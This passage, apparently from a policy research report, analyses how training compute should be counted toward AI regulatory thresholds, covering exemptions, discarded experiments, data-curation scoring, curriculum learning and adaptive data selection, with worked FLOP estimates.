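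Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from capability training and can itself make a model more capable. They seem right about fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse some requests and follow others is often a single process, and all the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. An exemption would rarely change which side of a threshold a model falls on, but it could cause many disputes. Testing is easier to separate from capability training because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

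Casper and colleagues list the two exemptions as principles of their own, and the remaining four of their seven are mostly about procedure:

- Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, for example when they buy outputs from a closed model.
- They must produce an itemised report with the purpose of each activity, the calculation behind its total and the reasons for any exemption.
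- Separate thresholds for money and compute should each be enough to trigger the duties. A developer could otherwise stay below a compute threshold by paying people to write data, or below a cost threshold by generating the data with a model.
- Regulators should update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The first principle is hard to apply when it isn't clear where a project begins. For example, a company may spend years on basic research before it uses the results in a model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear, and they rely on the itemised reports to show regulators how developers have dealt with them. They acknowledge that these reports add to developers' work and could expose sensitive information.

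Casper and colleagues' objection to excluding recomputation is harder to defend. Repeating forward passes to save memory can add a third to the operations in a training run without improving the model. They worry that developers could abuse exclusions, but a regulator who knows the numbers of parameters and tokens can roughly estimate how much repeated computation to expect.

### The industry's rules

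In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, recommended a narrower count in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Developers would leave out recomputation, because it only saves memory, and discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. They could also use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

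The Forum treats separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together, at least in part. For example, a chatbot might send easy questions to one model and hard questions to another, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Forum's rule, these are two models, each below the European threshold. Erben and colleagues also keep such models separate, because combining them changes no parameters and typically creates no new abilities. Casper and colleagues count compute for the whole system, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Forum's rule has an odd result if the developer then joins the two models and briefly trains them together, because this small amount of training doubles the count.

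The Frontier Model Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data, data curation or teacher models. Casper and colleagues criticise the brief mainly for what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer uses little compute to train a student model and never counts the compute used to train its teacher.

The table applies the schemes to a hypothetical project, with amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP. It includes the European Commission's guidelines for comparison and does not apply the allowance for small items in R3.

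| Activity | Amount | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes of the released model | 7 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Rollouts during reinforcement learning | 1 | Counted | Not addressed | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data from an older model | 2.5 | Left out | Not addressed | Counted | Counted |
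| Discarded experiments | 5 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Total | 15.5 | 8 | 7 to 10.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

The same model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold under R1 and above it under the Commission's guidelines. The Forum's brief allows either result.

### Five bases for a definition

These schemes draw on five bases: effect on the parameters, dependence on the model's state, the developer's intent, contribution to capability, and size.

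Whether a method updates the model's parameters is the easiest test to check, because training records show which runs did so. Used alone, this test misses most of the compute when a model learns from large amounts of generated data. Testing whether the computation depends on the model's state captures some of that compute, but the developer then needs records of which version of which model produced each batch of data.

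One possible test is the developer's intent, which appears in recital 111 and in the exemption for risk reduction that Casper and colleagues propose. This test adapts well to new methods, since a developer normally has a reason for using one. But developers often have several reasons, and a company could describe the same experiment as either safety research or product development. A regulator would have to rely on the company's own internal documents.

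Contribution to capability, the test in the Commission's general rule, is closest to the threshold's purpose but the hardest to establish. Erben and colleagues point out that even with complete records of every auxiliary model, it would be very difficult to tell how much the compute used on those models improved the data. Even if someone measured the improvement, they would have no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations. Epoch AI adds that methods interact, so the benefit of reasoning training may depend on the pre-trained model and the reward model. In practice, a regulator can ask only whether an activity contributed at all and then count all of its compute, even for a filter that barely helped.

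An operation's size can only show whether it is worth the trouble of counting, so a size test has to supplement another test that determines whether the operation belongs in the total.

How precise a definition needs to be depends on its use. Heim and Koessler want to use compute thresholds to pick out models for closer examination, then evaluations to determine what those models can do. For that purpose, a basis for counting compute that developers can apply from their records is more useful than one that tracks capability better in theory but nobody can measure. This favours starting with parameter updates and adding specific rules for generated data.

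### Lists and open tests

A closed list of techniques would spare developers most of this interpretation, but it would quickly become outdated. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models increased the share of compute used after pre-training. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate entire training environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. A list that names "synthetic data generation" might not cover this. A closed list also shows developers which methods don't count, giving them a reason to shift compute to those methods.

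Amending the list also causes problems. A developer might plan a model around an unlisted technique and expect to stay below the threshold. If the regulator adds the technique after training starts, the developer could face duties it hadn't planned for. Training usually takes months, but plans for products built on a model can cover several years.

An open test needs fewer amendments, but developers have to predict how a regulator will apply it. Suppose a company plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training and another 2 × 10^24 on a new way of generating training environments. It can't tell whether it will cross the European threshold until it knows whether the new method counts. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer by the AI developer Cohere, makes a related complaint and suggests that policymakers define more clearly how to calculate and measure FLOP.

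A general test with published examples reduces uncertainty about which methods count, and it can still cover methods that aren't among the examples. Under R1, the developer bears the remaining uncertainty, because a new method counts by default and the developer needs a reason to leave it out. Regulators could also publish their answers to unclear cases so that later developers wouldn't have to guess.

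### Discarded experiments

Developers use a lot of compute on experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, so not all of that work was discarded. The estimate combines reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of the cost of the final runs. It covers only OpenAI, although Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

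If each dollar bought the same number of operations, assigning all of this compute to the released models would multiply their totals by about ten. A model with a final run of 10^24 FLOP would then reach the European threshold. A regulator that wanted to count experiments would have to raise the threshold or accept many more models above it.

Most schemes don't count the compute used for experiments. Erben and colleagues compare experiments to earlier published research, which also helps developers build better models without becoming part of any one model's training. Counting experiments would mean dividing each one's compute among later models, and the company doesn't yet know how many there will be.

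Epoch AI also notes that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results with a fraction of the compute. If experiments counted, the original developer and the competitor could release nearly identical models with very different compute totals. The totals would differ because of who discovered the method, so they would be a poor guide to what either model can do.

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, argue that excluding discarded branches lets developers hide a substantial part of development. Experiments affect the final product. Epoch AI observes that testing whether a new algorithm works at scale often takes a lot of compute, which gives companies with more compute an advantage in efficiency.

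The case for counting experiments is strongest when the developer uses them to select a model. Suppose it trains ten full versions with different settings and releases the best. The other nine contribute no parameters, but the developer could not have chosen the best without them. The European Commission accepts this reasoning for private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection. The Commission doesn't say whether the same applies to complete training runs. Its exclusion covers compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, which hardly describes picking the run with the highest score. The Frontier Model Forum's rule would leave out the other nine runs.

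A regulator could exclude experiments from the total but require developers to report them separately. It could then check whether a company had trained several full versions of a model, or had used data from a supposedly discarded one. Epoch AI and its co-authors also suggest regulating whole organisations. A rule based on a company's total research compute would avoid the need to assign each experiment to a model, but it would not identify which of the company's models needed closer examination.

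## Data curation before training

Curating data before training can greatly improve a model, although most curation takes hardly any floating-point arithmetic. The exception is scoring, which runs a neural network on every candidate document to rate it.

### From web pages to a text dataset

Companies rarely publish how they curate their data. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, did so for FineWeb, a public dataset of English web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes each step and the small models trained to test it.

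Collection began with 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive. The text was extracted from the original HTML because Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained too many menus and too much boilerplate. A blocklist then removed adult sites, a language classifier picked out English pages, and simple rules dropped very repetitive ones. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

The language classifier, fastText, is a trained model, but a tiny one. It does little more than average short lists of numbers, one list per word, so it runs well on ordinary processors (CPUs).

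*Deduplication.* The same text often appears on many sites with small changes, so looking for exact copies isn't enough. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences, hashes each sequence to a number, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, the fraction of all their distinct sequences that appear in both.

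They repeated this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

The probability of flagging two documents as duplicates is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75, and over 99.9% at 0.9. The calculations are all integer arithmetic, which the American state laws also count, but they add very little compute. Applying 112 hash functions to 36 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^15 hash calculations. Even at a hundred operations per calculation, the total would be only 4 × 10^17 operations.

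Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models trained on them. To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that they had kept and another on text they had removed from it. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more adverts and lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages reappear in later snapshots while some junk appears only once. They then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

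The team that built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset, used text from an earlier failed attempt as a sample of bad text to compare with good text. They measured over 50 statistics on both samples, such as average line length, and derived 16 candidate filtering rules from the differences. They tested each rule with a training run and kept three, one of which drops documents in which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The final dataset also uses some older rules.

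Finally, the FineWeb team had a neural network rate every page for educational value and released the pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 as a separate dataset, FineWeb-Edu.

| Step | Tokens left | Usual hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, blocklist, language and repetition filters | 36 trillion | CPUs |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | CPUs |
| Rules about punctuation, line length and repeated lines | 15 trillion | CPUs |
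| Scoring for educational value | 1.3 trillion | The GPUs used for training |

Most developers then combine several datasets and decide what share of training each should get. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, lists FineWeb-Edu and FineMath among the model's data sources. FineMath contains 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. A developer who wanted it to make up 10% of a one-trillion-token run would have to train on it about three times.

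Setting these shares takes no computation, but finding good ones can require training trial models. Training a hundred models with a billion parameters each, every one on 20 billion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

### What scoring costs

Scoring takes one forward pass over each document, so its compute is

2 × (parameters of the scorer) × (tokens scored).

The tokens scored include those the developer later rejects, which for FineWeb-Edu made up more than nine-tenths of the total. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another dataset built from FineWeb, a looser cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. Scoring would have used the same amount of compute.

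Penedo and colleagues kept the cost down by scoring in two stages. They first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, rate 460,000 pages. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per page, this took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those ratings and ran it on the whole dataset. Had they used the large model for everything, scoring would have taken

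2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

a fifth of the European systemic-risk threshold.

Running the small classifier took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. In its own example for this chip, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%. On those assumptions, scoring took

6,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

The parameter formula gives a lower estimate of about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP for the classifier to read 15 trillion tokens. The classifier is an existing text model with about 110 million parameters and a very small trained layer on top. The two estimates probably differ because such a small model leaves much of a large chip idle, and they would agree if utilisation were 15%. The Commission's 50% is an assumption for training runs, and a provider who applied it to scoring could easily overstate the compute by a factor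 of three.

Comparing chip-hours avoids that problem. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens took 1,536 H100 hours. Scoring FineWeb therefore took about as many chip-hours as four such runs.

The table compares both estimates of the scoring compute with the compute for training three models. These include the test model that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu and a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model trained on one pass through the dataset.

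| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Scoring relative to training, by parameters | Scoring relative to training, by chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, 1.7 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10^21 | 92% | 300% |
| Hypothetical model, 7 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 5.5 × 10^22 | 6% | 20% |
| Any model at the systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Scoring data can take more compute than training a small research model, but a scorer of this size uses far too little to matter for the models that compute thresholds target. Scoring starts to matter when developers use large language models to process entire corpora.

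The test runs behind FineWeb took much more compute than the scoring. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100 hours to train over 70 models. At 50% utilisation, this is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models, although no test model had more than 1.71 billion parameters. The Commission would presumably leave these runs out of the count, since people used the results to choose the filters.

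### Images, audio and video

The formula also works for other modalities, but the scorers check different things.

Developers usually filter captioned pictures by checking whether the caption describes the picture. They run both through a model that gives matching pictures and texts similar representations, and they drop pairs whose similarity is below a cut-off. If the model has 300 million parameters and splits each picture into 256 patches, processing one picture takes about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and processing ten billion takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The captions add little compute because they are short. Simpler checks, such as minimum resolution or caption length, take less compute and need no neural network.

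Recorded speech often comes with a transcript of doubtful quality, such as subtitles uploaded with a video. Developers can run a speech recogniser on the recording and compare its output with the transcript. If too many words differ, they discard the recording or at least the transcript. Processing a million hours of audio with a one-billion-parameter recogniser, at 50 tokens per second of audio, would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

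Developers usually filter video in several steps. They first cut it into scenes, often by looking for sudden changes in colour between neighbouring frames, which a CPU can do. They then use classical image processing or a neural network to measure motion, so they can drop still images and shaky footage. Finally, they may score individual frames for picture quality or for how well they match a description.

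The compute for scoring video depends heavily on how many frames the developer scores. A one-minute clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. Running the image scorer above on every frame of 100 million such clips would take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, while scoring one frame per second would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so scoring every frame would probably improve the selection very little.

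### How much curation improves a model

Researchers measure the effect of curation by training identical models on different datasets. Penedo and colleagues gave every model in a comparison the same size, number of tokens and settings. They trained two models on each version of the data, each on a different random sample, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

Filtering FineWeb for educational value to create FineWeb-Edu raised the trained model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, another public dataset, took about 300 billion. If the models are the same size, training on FineWeb-Edu used roughly one-eighth of the compute to reach the same score on this one test.

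These gains don't carry over to every task. The classifier favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment or travel, and MMLU and ARC are school-like tests, so part of the apparent gain in quality comes from a closer match between the training data and the tests. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting text from Reddit and the web in general.

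DataComp-LM is a benchmark for text curation in which participants choose their own training data but use a fixed training recipe. The pool contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and the organisers' dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 3.8 trillion of them. Their quality filter is a fastText classifier, which needs almost no compute compared with a neural scorer. The compute a developer uses for scoring is therefore a poor measure of how much the filter improves the model.

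The best filter also depends on how much compute the developer has for training. A strict filter leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it repeatedly, and the benefit of repetition declines after about four passes. A model with 100 billion parameters trained with 10^25 FLOP processes about 17 trillion tokens. If it trained only on FineWeb-Edu, it would go through the whole dataset 13 times.

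According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), Goyal and colleagues derived a formula in 2024 that uses the compute budget to predict how strictly to filter data for image-text models, and they recommended looser filters for large budgets.

Repetition is only part of the explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models saw each text only once. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The top 3% gave the best results at small compute budgets, but looser filters overtook it as compute grew. Larger models seem able to learn from messier text that only hinders small ones. When the researchers kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, the best cut-off changed much more slowly.

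Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models need filtered data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version until the results stopped improving or they reached their compute limit. Most of the filters always helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions.

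In one experiment, researchers tripled the size of a training sample by adding web pages whose words they had put in random order. A 330-million-parameter model performed better with the added pages than without them. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains the words "France" and "Paris".

Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only after a lot of training, and the amount needed rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text pulled ahead after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, but needed ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would outperform one standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and 100,000 times the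 European threshold. This is a very long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the 10-billion-token sample. Filtering probably still helps for any model that regulators are likely to see soon, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

Even so, these results make a rule based on contribution to capability hard to apply, because the same filter, run on the same text, can improve one model and hold back a larger one. A regulator who took "contributed" literally would have to count the compute used to score the text for the first model but not for the second.

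### Whether scoring passes count

The Biden administration's abandoned export rule for model weights counted compute used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not for "the collection and curation of the input training data", according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

Erben and colleagues would exclude curation too, because other developers could reuse the dataset. They also exclude operations that a developer could perform at any time without affecting the result of training. The scoring of FineWeb fits this description well, since the classifier would have given each page the same score a year earlier.

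Compute used to filter data doesn't count toward the total, whether or not the developer shares the dataset. For example, a company could use a 70-billion-parameter model to select the best of 15 trillion tokens, train a single model on them and keep the dataset private. The 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP used for filtering would still be excluded.

The European Commission's guidelines don't address whether compute used to score data counts toward the EU thresholds, so the answer depends on interpretation. Scoring most likely doesn't count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because it doesn't contribute directly to parameter updates. On the most natural reading, it does count toward the systemic-risk threshold. The general rule for that threshold covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, and developers score data because they expect a better model. The exclusion for auxiliary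 models doesn't change this, because it covers training the scorer but not running it.

The Commission's rule for private synthetic data supports the same conclusion, because it counts the compute used to generate discarded samples as well as selected ones. A developer who scores 100 web pages and keeps ten is also selecting data, so it would be odd to leave out the compute used to score the rejected pages. The cases do differ in that generating a sample creates new text.

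Counting the compute used for data curation can push a model over a regulatory threshold. If training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and scoring the corpus with a 70-billion-parameter model takes another 2.1 × 10^24, the total is 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10^25. Excluding curation compute would encourage developers to put more compute into selecting data and less into training.

The main argument against counting curation compute is that many models share the same datasets. EngGPT2's developers, for example, used FineWeb-Edu without running the classifier themselves. If every user had to add the full 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, regulators would count the same computation many times. If users split the total, each model's share would shrink whenever someone else downloaded the dataset. Datasets also build on one another, as GneissWeb does on FineWeb, so a developer would have to trace several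 rounds of filtering.

Records of the compute used for data curation often don't exist. Penedo and colleagues published the hours they used for scoring, but researchers commonly report only the training runs. *Search From the Start* (2026), for example, gives chip-hours for training language models on educational web text and states that these figures exclude annotation and test runs.

The Commission could avoid most of this by adopting the exemption for free datasets that Casper and colleagues propose. It already excludes the generation of public synthetic data, so it would make little sense to treat the filtering of public human text more strictly. Providers would then count only the scoring they run or commission for private datasets. Two companies with identical data could still have different totals, but each would need only its own records and those of its contractors.

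A size limit would remove most of the remaining work. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed 5% allowance equals 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the systemic-risk threshold. A model scoring a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 17 billion parameters to use that much compute, roughly 150 times as many as the one used for FineWeb-Edu.

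## Curriculum learning and data selection during training

Filtering determines which examples a model trains on. Developers can also control when the model sees each one, which is called curriculum learning. A curriculum combines a difficulty score for each example with a schedule that sets how hard the examples are at each point in training. A curriculum fixed in advance adds almost no operations. If the selection depends on what the model has learned so far, that model or another has to process candidate examples that are never used for training, which can take more compute than the training itself.

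### Scores and schedules

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines a curriculum by giving each example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights never fall during training, and all of them reach 1 by the end. The mixture of examples must also become more varied over time. In the simplest case, training starts with a small set of easy examples and adds harder ones until it covers the whole dataset.

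Other schedules divide the data into groups by difficulty. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, use ten equal groups and go through them from easy to hard. Their linear schedule takes the same number of tokens from each group. Their quadratic schedule gives group k a share of

(k + 1)² ÷ (2² + 3² + … + 11²),

so the hardest group supplies 24% of the tokens and the easiest 0.8%. This changes the mix of data as well as its order, and any improvement could come from either.

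### What a curriculum costs

Simple difficulty measures, such as text length or how well a text compresses, can run on ordinary processors. Sorting 15 billion documents by such a score takes roughly 5 × 10^11 comparisons, a negligible amount of compute compared with a training run.

Some fixed orders require a neural network. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, takes one forward pass to compute. With a one-billion-parameter model, scoring 15 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes a measure that takes more compute. It requires training a surrogate model on randomly ordered data, then ranking documents by their estimated influence on the surrogate's output. If the surrogate is as large as the final model and sees as much data, training it doubles the compute, even before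 the documents are ranked.

An adaptive curriculum, such as active learning, repeats the scoring as the model learns. Online batch selection does this at every step by scoring a large batch of candidates and training on only part of it.

Suppose the developer keeps a fraction f of the candidates. For each token the model trains on, a scorer with S parameters must process 1/f tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Adding the ordinary training step gives a cost per trained token of

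6P + 2S/f.

| Fraction kept (f) | Scorer size (S) | FLOP per trained token | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | P | 10P | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | P | 16P | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | P | 26P | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | P/10 | 7P | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | P/10 | 8P | 1.3 |

If the model scores its own candidates, the developer can reuse the forward pass for those it keeps, which cuts compute from 26P to 24P. At 26P, selection saves compute overall only if the model reaches the same performance with less than 23% of the usual number of training tokens.

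### Evidence on fixed orders

Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The curriculum started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. They tried several switching points, with 20 random starts for each, and got the lowest error when the network spent half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. Since the curriculum gave the network more examples in total, they trained another network on both sets mixed together. It did worse than the best curriculum, so the extra examples don't explain the whole gain.

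Their language experiment had a smaller effect. The model learned to rank possible next words in Wikipedia text, with a curriculum that expanded its vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. Assuming natural logarithms, these correspond to typical ranks of about 16 and 17.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image classifiers and found almost no benefit from ordering examples by difficulty under normal conditions. They tested 180 schedules with examples in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. Because the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck, they also split 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as a baseline. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but none was significantly better than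 this baseline, and random order did as well as the other two orders.

Easy-to-hard order did help when the researchers cut training from 100 passes through the data to five or one. This case may be more relevant to language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times. The order also helped when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. At two of those noise levels, though, the best schedule amounted to ignoring the mislabelled images throughout training, which is a form of data filtering.

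Zhang and colleagues trained more than 200 language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and report that curricula match the performance of random ordering in 18–45% fewer steps. In the strict-ordering experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens arranged from easy to hard. Most orderings outperformed the random baseline for the first 4 billion tokens, and then their lead narrowed. Ordering by vocabulary variety still reached a best score 1.8% above the baseline. Ordering by compressibility worked best when the easy-to-hard sequence was repeated ten times, matching the baseline's best score in 41.7% fewer steps and eventually exceeding it by 2.2%.

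These figures probably overstate the benefit of curricula somewhat. The 45% comes from a run that took 45.3% fewer steps to reach 99.5% of the baseline's best score, a slightly easier target than matching it. Zhang and colleagues also trained one model for each of 18 combinations of measure and schedule, so the problem that Wu and colleagues corrected for arises here too. The 10-billion-token runs each used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the European systemic-risk threshold.

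Other language-model results are mixed. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) reports that a curriculum based on simple difficulty measures did no better than random order. Training a very small model on Simple Wikipedia articles before ordinary ones did help, and the reverse order hurt performance. Here the difficulty labels came from people who had set out to write simply, and these labels may capture something that word counts miss.

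*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three linguistic curricula on Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference shrank with model size. Sorting by difficulty also grouped texts from the same sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. These results give little reason to expect a large gain from difficulty ordering alone in a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

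### Selection while the model learns

The evidence for adaptive selection is stronger, at least for models that match images with text. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called JEST. In a typical run, JEST scores 163,840 captioned images at each step and trains on 32,768 of them.

The score is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a reference model, which was trained on a smaller, carefully curated dataset. A large difference identifies pairs that the model in training hasn't learned yet but the reference model handles well. Picking the pairs with the highest loss worked less well, because many of them are noisy.

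How useful a pair is also depends on the rest of the batch, since this kind of training compares each image with the other captions. JEST therefore fills the batch in 16 rounds. After each round, it rates the remaining candidates against the pairs already chosen, using stored outputs of the two models so it doesn't have to run the models again.

Evans and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on 3 billion examples. The table gives the number of examples JEST needed to match the baseline and the compute implied by their formula. The formula assumes the developer has already stored the reference model's outputs and reuses the forward pass for the chosen pairs.

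| Share of candidates discarded | Examples needed | Compute per example, relative to ordinary training | Total compute, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 billion | 1.33 | 89% |
| 80% | 1 billion | 2.33 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.67 billion | 4 | 89% |

Discarding 90% reduced the number of training examples by a factor of 4.5, but scoring used most of the compute this saved. Counting only the training passes would give a 78% drop in compute, when the actual drop was 11%.

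A more compute-efficient version scores the images at low resolution and trains on half of each batch at low resolution. This lowers the extra compute per step from 133% to 10%. With a better reference model, it slightly outperformed SigLIP, an established image-text model, after training on 4 billion examples instead of 40 billion, using 11% of the compute.

The 11% figure doesn't include training the reference model. Evans and colleagues list 5 billion training examples for a reference model of this kind. If the reference model was the same size as the model it guided, counting its training would bring the total to about 24% of SigLIP's compute. That's still a large saving, and later projects could reuse the same reference model.

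JEST also made some filtering before training unnecessary. Without that filtering, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell by about four percentage points with ordinary training and by 0.2 points with JEST.

### Saving the best data for last

A schedule can order data by quality instead of difficulty. Developers often save scarce, high-quality data for the end of pre-training or for mid-training, so later updates have less chance to overwrite what the model learned from it. They also tend to make updates smaller towards the end of a run, which helps the model settle on the final data.

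Some of the ordering experiments provide indirect evidence on this. When Zhang and colleagues sorted text by perplexity, the model did well early but got worse in the later phases, when it trained on the texts that are hardest to predict. They suspect that many of those texts were noisy. Ending on bad data therefore seems harmful, but this doesn't establish how much a carefully selected final phase would help.

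Switching to higher-quality data for the last phase of training doesn't change the compute count. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the last 5% of training takes 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, whether the text is random web pages or textbooks.

Finding the best final mixture can take much more compute. Suppose the developer copies the model just before the last phase, trains ten copies on different mixtures and releases the best. Training the nine rejected copies takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting that compute would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but whether it counts is unresolved, as it is for discarded full-length runs.

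### Schedules for other kinds of data

For text, developers commonly vary sequence length and the data mixture during training. Starting with short sequences saves some attention compute, but the 6PD formula omits attention, so it gives the same total either way. Changing the share of code or mathematics over time does not affect total compute.

Training for an image model can start at low resolution. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 64 patches and one of 256 by 256 has 256. Showing half the pictures at the lower resolution reduces the average to 160 patches per picture, so training takes about 63% as much compute as it would entirely at full resolution. A developer must therefore count patches rather than pictures. Wu and colleagues didn't test such schedules, so their negative result doesn't apply here.

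Video training can start with single images or short clips and move to longer ones. Going from two seconds to sixteen at the same frame rate multiplies the tokens per clip by eight. If every token attends to every other, attention takes 64 times as much compute per clip, and the 6PD estimate becomes less accurate. Audio training can likewise move to longer recordings.

In reinforcement learning, the schedule is usually based on task difficulty. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, and Bengio and colleagues suggested that learners should focus on examples near the limit of their abilities. To find problems at that level, the developer has to let the model attempt them and may then discard many of the rollouts.

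### How the rules treat ordering and selection

Training on data in a fixed order adds nothing to the compute count under any of the laws or proposals, however much it improves training. If the 41.7% saving in steps held for large models, a developer could match a run of 10^25 FLOP with 5.8 × 10^24 and stay well below the European threshold. The experiments on small models don't justify expecting a saving that large, but a compute threshold wouldn't reflect one if it occurred.

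Under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, adaptive selection counts because it depends on the model's current state. In JEST, scoring by the model in training clearly counts, but it is less clear whether producing the reference model's outputs does. Those outputs don't depend on the state of the model in training, and a developer can store and reuse them, which suggests excluding them. But Erben and colleagues also say that running a frozen teacher or preference model should count, and a reference model does a similar job.

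As with synthetic data, a developer near a threshold could keep the compute used for data selection from counting by having an earlier model select the data before training starts, though the selection would be somewhat worse.

The European Commission counts discarded synthetic samples but doesn't mention real examples that a model scores and rejects. The scoring passes probably count towards the systemic-risk threshold but not the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, as with filtering before training. The case for counting them towards the higher threshold is stronger than for earlier filtering, because the passes are part of the training loop and serve one particular model.

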